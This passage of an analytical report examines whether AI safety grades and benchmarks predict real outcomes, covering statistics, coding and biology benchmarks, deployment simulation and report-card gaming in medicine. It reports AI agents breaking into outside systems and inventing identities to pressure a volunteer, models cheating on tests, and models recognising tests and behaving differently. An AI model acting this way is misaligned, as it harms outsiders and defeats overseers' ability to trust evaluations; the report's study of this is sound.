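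With nine companies, z must therefore be at least 2.8 / √6 ≈ 1.14, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.82. A correlation that strong would be highly unusual for a rating based on documents. The table gives the power for weaker correlations, which is the same whether they are positive or negative.

| Correlation to detect | Power with 9 companies | Companies needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
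| 0.82 | About 80% | 9 |
| 0.60 | About 40% | 20 |
| 0.50 | About 27% | 29 |
| 0.35 | About 14% | 62 |

The last row is the most realistic, because noise can easily shrink a true correlation of 0.6 to about 0.35. A researcher would need about 60 companies to detect the weaker correlation, and fewer than 60 build the most advanced models. With nine companies, she would fail to detect it about six times out of seven, even though the rating is useful. A report that the grades had no significant relationship with incidents would therefore be almost no evidence against the index.

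The correlation of 0.89 with break-ins is statistically significant even with nine companies, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the significance test doesn't account for a shared contractor or uneven disclosure, which would still distort the result with 60 companies.

Treating each new model as a separate case would enlarge the sample, but by less than the number of models suggests, because models from the same company share staff, methods and policies. Nine companies with four models each would give 36 models. If the outcomes of any two models from the same company correlate at 0.5, those 36 provide only as much information about companies' grades as 36 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) ≈ 14 independent models.

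### What a record of zero means

A company with no incidents may be safe, or it may have had few chances for one to happen. If an agent breaks into an outside system in a share p of its test runs, the probability of no break-ins in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no break-ins. The answer is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

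Suppose one company has had no break-ins in 100 hacking tests, and another has had three in 10,000. The first company's true break-in rate could be as high as 3 per cent. By the same standard, the second company's true rate is probably below 0.08 per cent. The second company therefore has much better evidence that its models are safe, even though it has had three break-ins.

To apply this to Mistral or DeepSeek, a researcher would need to know how many comparable tests each company ran. If a company ran none, its lack of break-ins in tests is no evidence.

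Choosing what to count as exposure also takes judgement. Anthropic's own figures allow at least three calculations.

| What counts as exposure | Number | Runs with a break-in | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs in the first review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,501 |
| Transcripts that the first stage of the wider search flagged | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

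The first and last rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, although they describe almost the same events. The first is the most suitable for comparing companies, because it covers test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered little opportunity for a break-in. If Anthropic used the largest number and OpenAI the smallest, comparing them would be meaningless.

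### What databases and reporting laws supply

Two public collections could help a researcher draw up a list of incidents. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports from anyone. Its editors group reports about the same event and record who allegedly built and used the system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories about AI. It covers both incidents and hazards, which are events that could have led to harm.

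Both collections depend heavily on news reports, so they usually omit break-ins that neither the company nor the victim announces. They may also contain more stories about famous companies. Neither provides a measure of exposure, such as the number of users or test runs, so a researcher can use them to find cases but not to calculate rates.

Reporting laws should eventually reveal incidents that the press never hears about. Since January 2026, California's SB-53 has required developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an authority. But the definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, so many of the 2026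 break-ins probably fall outside it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Companies can sign a code of practice to show compliance, and it sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that could include some of the break-ins. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

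Neither law gives outsiders the data for a comparison. California will publish yearly summaries from 2027, but without companies' names, and the European reports go to officials. Companies can also report only the incidents they notice. The officials who receive the reports could match named companies' incidents with their grades and publish only the correlation, especially if they also asked each company for the number of test runs and users.

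### Detection that does not depend on the company

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has already shown how to collect better data. In late July 2026, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. He refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

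AISI gives the number of runs for the two models that misbehaved, and the rest follows by subtraction.

| Model | Company | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five others | Not named in the summary | 44 | 0 | 0%, with an upper bound of about 7% |

These figures improve on the list of break-ins because the exposure is known and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI decided whether anyone would look for misconduct. The company with the highest grade had the model with the worst record on this outcome.

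The comparison is still weaker than it looks from the count of nine cases in 43 runs, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and AISI attributes most of the misconduct to a single sustained line of activity. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. If Mythos 5 received more of these faulty instructions than the other models, the comparison was unfair to it.

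AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. This makes sense when measuring what a model can do, but a company's grade partly reflects such safeguards. A test of the grades would need runs with the filters both on and off.

AISI discovered the problem when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. It then reviewed all the runs, and now plans to monitor tests as they happen. Other outsiders have found it harder to identify who was responsible. The research lab Transluce detected failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, but could not confidently link them to OpenAI.

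Outside reviewers can compare companies' incident counts fairly only if the companies give them the same access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face break-in, but only the events from 7 to 13 July. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of its incidents and runs for at least eight weeks. If METR finds more problems at Anthropic than at OpenAI, the wider search may be the reason.

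### Near misses and changes over time

Near misses are more common than break-ins and can reveal a problem before it causes harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. A researcher who counted these escapes in June might have identified a problem before the breach.

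Testers can also produce near misses on purpose. AISI ran 475 tests on each of five leading models and found that all five tried to cheat, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). With that many tests, chance has little effect on the measured rate. If a model cheats 10 per cent of the time, the result will typically be within about 1.4 percentage points of that. But cheating in a test is not harm, so someone would have to check whether models that cheat more also cause more incidents.

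Better measurement reduces the number of companies a study needs. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the rating has a reliability of 0.7, using repeated tests to raise the outcome's reliability from 0.5 to nearly 1 would increase the observed correlation from 0.35 to about 0.6 × √0.7 ≈ 0.50. A researcher would then need about 29 companies rather than 62. Even 29 is three times as many as the index covers.

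Researchers can also compare each company with itself, as Goodman did with American states, to set aside lasting differences between companies, such as size or openness. Anthropic recreated part of its most serious incident as a simulation and tested several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. A single grade for the company cannot capture such differences between its models.

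Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it warns that the results may not apply to real systems. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation. An outside tester could repeat the tests with old and new models from all nine companies. If models improved most at companies whose grades had risen, that would be better evidence for the index than a ranking of companies by past incidents.

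### A plan for the next edition

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 report has no section that compares its earlier grades with later incidents. For its next edition, the institute could publish a plan for such a comparison together with the grades:

1. Define one main outcome, for example an agent's unauthorised action against an outside system, and count cases with a common cause only once.
2. Ask an outside tester to run the same tasks the same number of times on each company's strongest model, with its normal safeguards on and then off.
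3. Record near misses separately from successful break-ins.
4. Repeat the tests on older models, so that each company has a record over time.
5. Collect real incidents for a year after grading, wait another year for late disclosures, and report them with the number of users or test runs.
6. Publish the grades without Current Harms, and state in advance what result would count against them.

The second step would remove much of the disclosure bias, because every company would face the same search. It would be hardest to arrange for closed models, whose makers would have to give the tester access and permission to switch off safeguards. If a company refused, the institute would have to report the missing data without treating it as either a failure or a clean record.

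With nine companies, the institute's first comparison could detect only a very strong relationship between grades and outcomes. Later editions would mostly cover the same companies, so they would add information slowly. In the meantime, the tests could show more about particular safeguards than about the overall grade. If the same model attacked outsiders in 20 per cent of runs without a filter and 2 per cent with it, a few hundred runs would be enough to show that the filter helped. The institute could then give that filter more weight in its grades.

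## Checking AI benchmarks against measured capability

A few hundred test runs can show that a safety filter helps, but only if models behave in the test as they do in ordinary use. The benchmarks used to grade AI companies depend on the same assumption. Researchers have often compared benchmark scores with what models do outside the test. Others rate the benchmarks themselves, but there is very little evidence on whether highly rated benchmarks predict models' behavior outside the test better than others do.

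### Faulty tasks in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, a model reads a description of a problem and changes the code to fix it, and it passes if its code passes all of the hidden tests. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after three engineers had separately screened each of 1,699 candidate tasks. It became a standard measure of how well models write software.

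OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent). The most common fault was that the tests required details a correct solution didn't need. The tests for one task require a function name that isn't in the task description, so an otherwise correct solution fails unless the model happens to choose that name.

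These 82 tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent. The best score had risen slowly over the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, which may have reflected the limits of the benchmark more than those of the models.

But models had solved some tasks that should have been almost impossible, including 31 solved by GPT-5.2. The tasks and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that its own models and those of Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of them from memory. Faulty tests lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it, so a model that scores 80 per cent could be better or worse at programming than its score indicates.

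OpenAI advised other companies to switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less memorisation, and then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

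The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If the 30 per cent of tasks that are broken were all impossible, no model could have scored above 70 per cent, so models must be passing some of them. Some of these tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in which ones people trust, but it published examples from SWE-bench Verified that outsiders can check.

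### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Code can pass every test and still be unusable because it is badly written or breaks something that the tests don't cover. The research organisation METR investigated this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and developers merge it if they accept it. METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes by five AI models, without telling them who wrote each one.

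The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark's. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

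The benchmark scores also didn't reflect differences between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks in METR's sample and Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but the maintainers' reviews showed that GPT-5's code was substantially lower in quality.

The comparison put the models at some disadvantage because they had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after maintainers object. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write cleaner code.

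METR also looked for tests that reject good solutions, the fault that worried OpenAI, and found them in only one of 27 tasks. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as about 19 per cent, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit. OpenAI had also chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. Together, the two studies show that SWE-bench Verified rejects some correct solutions and accepts many that maintainers would send back.

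### From passing tests to shipped software

Companies buy coding tools to produce more software, but a benchmark score is an uncertain guide to whether they will. In early 2025, the best models could solve 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, yet experienced developers in another METR experiment worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* found better results with a simpler AI tool, which suggests code as developers type. It combines three earlier experiments in which companies gave the tool to a random subset of their developers. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6 to 46 per cent.

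More recent studies cover much stronger models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though some of this increase would have happened without AI. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI had raised output by 46%.

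The developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the estimate depends on the method. Under two stricter methods, the average effect of adopting AI was only about 1.14 and 1.18 times, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with experience.

The study is large and is good evidence that AI tools increased the number of pull requests, but it cannot show that models with higher benchmark scores increased it more. The researchers looked for a jump in output after the release of each of three Anthropic models. They ran the same check for August 2025, when none of them was released, and found an equally large jump. Use of AI tools was rising steeply across the company, so they could not separate the effect of a new model from that of heavier use.

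In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared successive generations of AI coding tools. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Tools that complete code as people type raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the total gain to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180 per cent.

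Benchmark scores would suggest the same order, since the models behind newer tools generally score higher. But the tools also differ in design. An agent that can run a program and correct its own mistakes might help more than autocomplete even if both use the same model.

The gains shrink as the work gets closer to a finished product.

| What the researchers counted | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
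|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. More new apps appeared overall, but people's total use of them in their first three months did not increase. The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code. Code review was strained at the company that He and colleagues studied, where each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is some evidence that quality didn't collapse.

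A coding benchmark imitates one of these steps, writing a change that solves a stated problem. Like a college's syllabus, it is several steps away from the result people care about, and a higher score can be accurate without leading to much more useful software.

### Written biology tests and work in a laboratory

AI companies use biology benchmarks to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025, Götting and colleagues reported in *Virology Capabilities Test* that OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8 per cent of difficult questions about laboratory work, while expert virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own fields.

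Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models helped beginners with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

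Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts had forecast 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it.

Nine successes are too few to show that AI gave no help. The trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The experts' forecast implied that people with AI would succeed 27 / 12 = 2.25 times as often as people without it, which is within the trial's margin of error of 0.24 to 2.62 times. The experts could therefore still be right about how much AI helps, although they were clearly wrong about how many beginners would succeed.

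Other results suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and more people in the AI group completed 21 of them. From all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

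Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between results on the written tests and in the laboratory. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Beginners may also use the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment.

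A high score on the virology test may be valid evidence that a model knows a lot about laboratory work, but it is weak evidence of how much an untrained person can do with it. The trial doesn't show that current models are safe, because it used models from mid-2025, and later ones may be better at guiding beginners.

### Safety benchmarks and general ability

Developers also use benchmarks to show that their models are becoming safer. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues questioned whether the benchmarks show this. For each of dozens of models, they combined scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one number for general capability. They then calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with that number.

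Many of the correlations were high. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. That leaves about 36 per cent of the variation in its scores for everything else, including noise. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score by making its model larger and then present the increase as progress on honesty, which the researchers called safetywashing. Other safety benchmarks had weak or negative correlations. On a test of dangerous knowledge, for example, more capable models scored as less safe because they had more of that knowledge.

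A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. More capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions, and users benefit from that whatever the cause. But if the benchmark mostly measures what a model knows, it has a construct validity problem, because it cannot show whether the company has done anything to make the model more honest.

*Safetywashing* compared benchmarks only with one another. Later research, which has compared safety tests with how models behave in use, suggests that models often recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified almost 100 per cent of traditional test material as a test, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently with the public.

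### Misbehaviour before and after release

OpenAI tried to solve this problem by testing models on real conversations. Its researchers take recent chats between users and an existing model, remove the last answer and have the new model write a replacement. An AI grader counts how often the new answers contain one of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content that the rules forbid or lies about having used a tool. After the new model is released, the same grader counts how often the same kinds of misbehaviour occur in its real conversations.

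Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested deployment simulation on about 1.3 million conversations with successive GPT-5 models. They compared it with one of OpenAI's standard safety tests, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, to see which better predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in the next model. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and the standard test 54 per cent, little better than chance. The comparison covers at most 27 cases.

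The simulation's predicted rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed ones on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 10 as equal to one from 10 to 100. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and so even a forecast that nothing will change can achieve a high correlation. Suppose three kinds occur at the following rates per 100,000 conversations.

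| Misbehaviour | Old model | New model | Forecast of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| C | 100 | 140 | 100 |

The forecast has a correlation of about 0.97 with the new rates, although it contains no information about the new model.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this simple forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average accuracy was no better. It was also closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These cases matter most to a company deciding whether to release a model, but nobody can identify them in advance.

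Williams and colleagues' predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and a few were off by much more. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator and present this to users as a search in 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Engineers can probably reduce these differences.

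Another weakness of the study is that the same AI grader judged the conversations before and after release. If the grader misses some lies, it will miss them both times, and the prediction will look accurate even though both counts are too low. The researchers finalized their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the real rates, but they had changed their method after the model's release.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers need ways to evaluate models under realistic conditions. When OpenAI tried the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An independent grader could therefore test several companies' models on the same conversations, but would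 still need the companies' own figures to check its predictions.

### Why capability is easier to check than safety

Each of these checks required counting what models did outside the benchmark, which is much easier for ordinary work than for serious harm.

| Outcome | What researchers could count |
|---|---|
| Maintainers' decisions on AI code | 296 reviews |
| Developers' output at one company | 196,212 pull requests in 28 months |
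| Misbehaviour in chats | About 1.3 million conversations |
| Beginners completing core biology tasks | 9 successes in eight weeks |
| Break-ins by AI agents | Cases at 4 of 9 companies |

Programmers propose thousands of changes a month and learn within days whether a colleague accepts each one, so if a coding benchmark overstates what a model can do, the model's users will soon notice. Common kinds of misbehaviour in chats can also be counted. But OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model did something disastrous once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have about a 10 per cent chance of including even one case.

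Researchers can also create the outcome they want to study when it is harmless. METR could ask maintainers to review as much AI-written code as it could pay for. Letting an AI model help with a real biological attack to test a benchmark's prediction would be unethical, so Hong and colleagues had to use a harmless substitute. Their eight-week trial still produced too few successes to settle the question.

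Working code usually keeps working, but a safeguard may fail once attackers find a way around it. A safety benchmark can therefore become less accurate even if the model stays the same.

Quick results help only if someone examines them. SWE-bench Verified was widely used for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit, although the tasks were public.

### Rating the benchmarks

Developers choosing a benchmark can consult *BetterBench* (2024), in which Anka Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria. The criteria include whether the makers defined the ability they wanted to test, consulted experts, published their code and named a contact for errors. The researchers found large differences in quality. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, scored much higher than MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects. Most of the benchmarks did not report the statistical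 significance of their results, and most were hard to replicate.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. The reviewers assessed construct validity, including whether each article defined the ability in question and whether the tasks represented it. Only 16 per cent of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and only about half offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

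Reporting benchmark scores without statistics can mislead readers even when every task is sound. If two models each have a true success rate of 80 per cent on tasks like those in a 500-task benchmark, chance would typically separate their scores by about √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat less if both tend to fail the same tasks. A one-point lead announced by a company may therefore be due to chance.

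Both projects grade what a benchmark's makers wrote and did, but do not measure whether its scores predict anything. The graders of teacher training and safety frameworks have the same limitation. The projects' criteria are sensible, and publishing a benchmark's code makes it easier for others to find mistakes. But it is still an open question whether benchmarks that meet more of the criteria contain fewer mistakes or predict better.

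### Did the faulty benchmarks score worse?

The obvious test is to compare the ratings with faults that came to light later. So far, the data allow only a crude version.

The errors found in MMLU support the low rating *BetterBench* gave it. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5 per cent of its questions contain errors, and they found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they checked. But MMLU is one of the most famous benchmarks, which gives people more reason to look for its errors. This would count as a success for the rating only if someone checked the higher-rated GPQA just as thoroughly and found fewer errors.

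*BetterBench* scored 24 benchmarks, but not SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro, the two coding benchmarks with the most detailed audits. They can still be used to test one thing *BetterBench* rewards, the involvement of experts. Three engineers approved every task in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least 16 per cent were faulty. The engineers' screening probably removed many worse tasks, but raters cannot treat expert review as proof that a benchmark's tasks are sound.

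OpenAI's advice to switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro was also an expert rating, and it can be checked against the company's own audits. OpenAI found faults in at least 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (16 per cent) and in between 27 and 34 per cent of those in SWE-bench Pro. The first figure is probably too low, because OpenAI examined only the hardest quarter of SWE-bench Verified but screened all of SWE-bench Pro. Memorised answers were less of a problem in SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI had evidently not looked closely enough at the benchmark's tasks before recommending it.

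A proper test of the existing ratings would draw a random sample of tasks from every rated benchmark, including those that nobody suspects. Engineers or subject experts who have not seen the ratings would then judge whether each task is sound. Sampling 100 tasks from each of the 24 benchmarks in *BetterBench* would mean judging 2,400 tasks. By the same calculation as for the AI companies, 24 benchmarks would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.55 between ratings and faults. All 445 benchmarks in the larger review would give the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.13.

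Checking so many by hand would be expensive, but AI agents could do much of the work. In OpenAI's second audit, the agents and a supervising researcher found 200 broken tasks and the human engineers found 249, so the agents missed some faults but found most of them. A benchmark's makers could run a similar check before publishing it.

Counting a benchmark's broken tasks would not show whether its scores predict anything. Every question in a virology test could have a correct answer, and the score could still be a poor predictor of what a beginner can do in a laboratory. For at least some benchmarks, researchers would also have to compare scores with an outside result, as METR did with the maintainers, and check whether the scores from highly rated benchmarks came closer to that result.

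## Whether scoring outcomes would distort them

Comparing grades with results is informative only if the comparison doesn't much change the results. Some critics of outcome-based grades doubt that this condition holds. An organisation that knows someone is counting its failures may turn away difficult cases or stop reporting what goes wrong, so its record may improve while its results get worse. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether publishing the death rates of American heart surgeons' patients had this kind of effect.

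### Death rates for heart surgeons

In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around blocked arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon rates that November. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, using only what hospitals had recorded. A surgeon who examines two patients with diabetes may see that one is much frailer, even if their records look the same.

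Suppose a hospital has 100 strong patients and 100 frail ones whose records look alike. With surgery, 1 per cent of the strong patients and 10 per cent of the frail ones die. Without surgery, 20 per cent of the frail patients die. If the hospital operates on everyone, 11 of the 200 die, a rate of 5.5 per cent. If it turns away half of the frail patients, 6 of its 150 surgical patients die, and its published death rate drops to 4 per cent. But 10 of the 50 patients it turned away also die, so total deaths rise from 11 to 16.

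In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing New York and Pennsylvania with other states from 1987 to 1994. They studied elderly patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme, and used hospital spending in the year before treatment as a sign of how ill each patient already was. Most bypass operations are planned, so surgeons can choose whom to accept, but hospitals have little choice about admitting heart attack patients, who need emergency care.

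| Average hospital spending in the year before treatment | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

Bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, but heart attack patients did not. After allowing for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated that bypass patients' earlier illness had fallen by 3.7 to 5.3 per cent.

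Once the states published death rates, heart attack patients who had already been in hospital the year before were more likely to return to hospital with heart failure within a year, by about 2.3 percentage points on a base of 9.4 per cent. The effect on deaths is less certain. The death rate among all heart attack patients rose by about 0.45 percentage points on a base of 33 per cent, an increase at the edge of statistical significance.

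Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33 per cent among New York's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 per cent nationwide. Elderly heart attack patients in the state also became more likely to have the operation. Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall in deaths when they looked only at people who had surgery, and they attributed it to surgeons choosing healthier patients. But Peterson and colleagues report that New York's surgical patients were becoming riskier, which makes that explanation doubtful for the years up to 1992.

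Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, compared hospitals within New York. In the year after the state first identified a hospital as having a high death rate, the hospital performed about five fewer bypass operations a month, a drop of roughly 10 per cent. Nearly all of the drop was among low-risk patients. If these hospitals had been refusing sick patients to keep their reported death rates down, the drop should have been among high-risk patients.

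Chen and Meinecke studied Pennsylvania in the early 1990s, when surgeons knew about the report cards but patients couldn't yet see the results (*Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality*, 2012). According to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), report cards seem to improve care and affect which patients surgeons accept only when the public can see them.

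Dranove and colleagues cite a 1996 survey in which 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the published rates. It is still unclear how much this harmed patients. Only two states published such detailed rates, so other changes in those states could be mistaken for an effect of publication, and Dranove and colleagues' study covers at most the first four years. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, note that reviews of public reporting in health care find mostly positive effects on patients, though the results of individual studies vary widely.

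### Looking less and reporting less

An AI company that loses points for every incident it discloses has a reason to search less and to stay silent about what it finds. Anthropic found its first three break-ins of 2026 by reviewing old test runs. If each incident carried a penalty, that review would have lowered Anthropic's grade, while a company that never looked would have kept its grade. A company could also stop running hacking tests, just as a surgeon can refuse frail patients. It would then have no break-ins during tests, but it would know less about what its models can do.

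Nursing homes show how inaccurate self-reported outcomes can be. The US government publishes how often residents of each home have falls that cause serious injury, using the homes' own reports. In 2025 the health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) checked these reports against hospitals' bills to Medicare. Its report, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls. Slides by the Long Term Care Community Coalition, LTCCC (2026), put the number of falls in the study at 42,864, so the homes left out about 18,400. Some homes may just have kept poor records, but a family choosing a home by its low fall rate would have been misled either way.

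### Gaming the nursing-home stars

Grading practices instead of outcomes would not solve the problem. Medicare rates each nursing home from one to five stars. Inspectors' findings set the starting number, and the home's own reports on staffing and quality of care can then add or remove stars.

*Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) found that the share of nursing homes with four or five stars for self-reported quality rose from about 40 per cent in 2009 to 60 per cent in 2013. Stars for staffing rose too, while the distribution of inspection stars stayed the same. This contrast is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems, because Medicare awards inspection stars largely by rank within each state. If every home improved equally, the number with five inspection stars would not change.

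The researchers' data on 1,219 Californian homes are more informative. Self-reported stars had a correlation of only about 0.2 with inspection stars in the same year, and a slightly negative one with those a year later. Homes that stood to profit more from a higher rating were also more likely to raise it through their own reports. Three-star homes made about $10 per patient per day, and five-star homes about $17.

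The correlations could also be low because inspections are noisy or check different things. Han and colleagues estimated that about 6 per cent of the homes under suspicion had probably inflated their reports, so exaggeration may explain only part of the rise.

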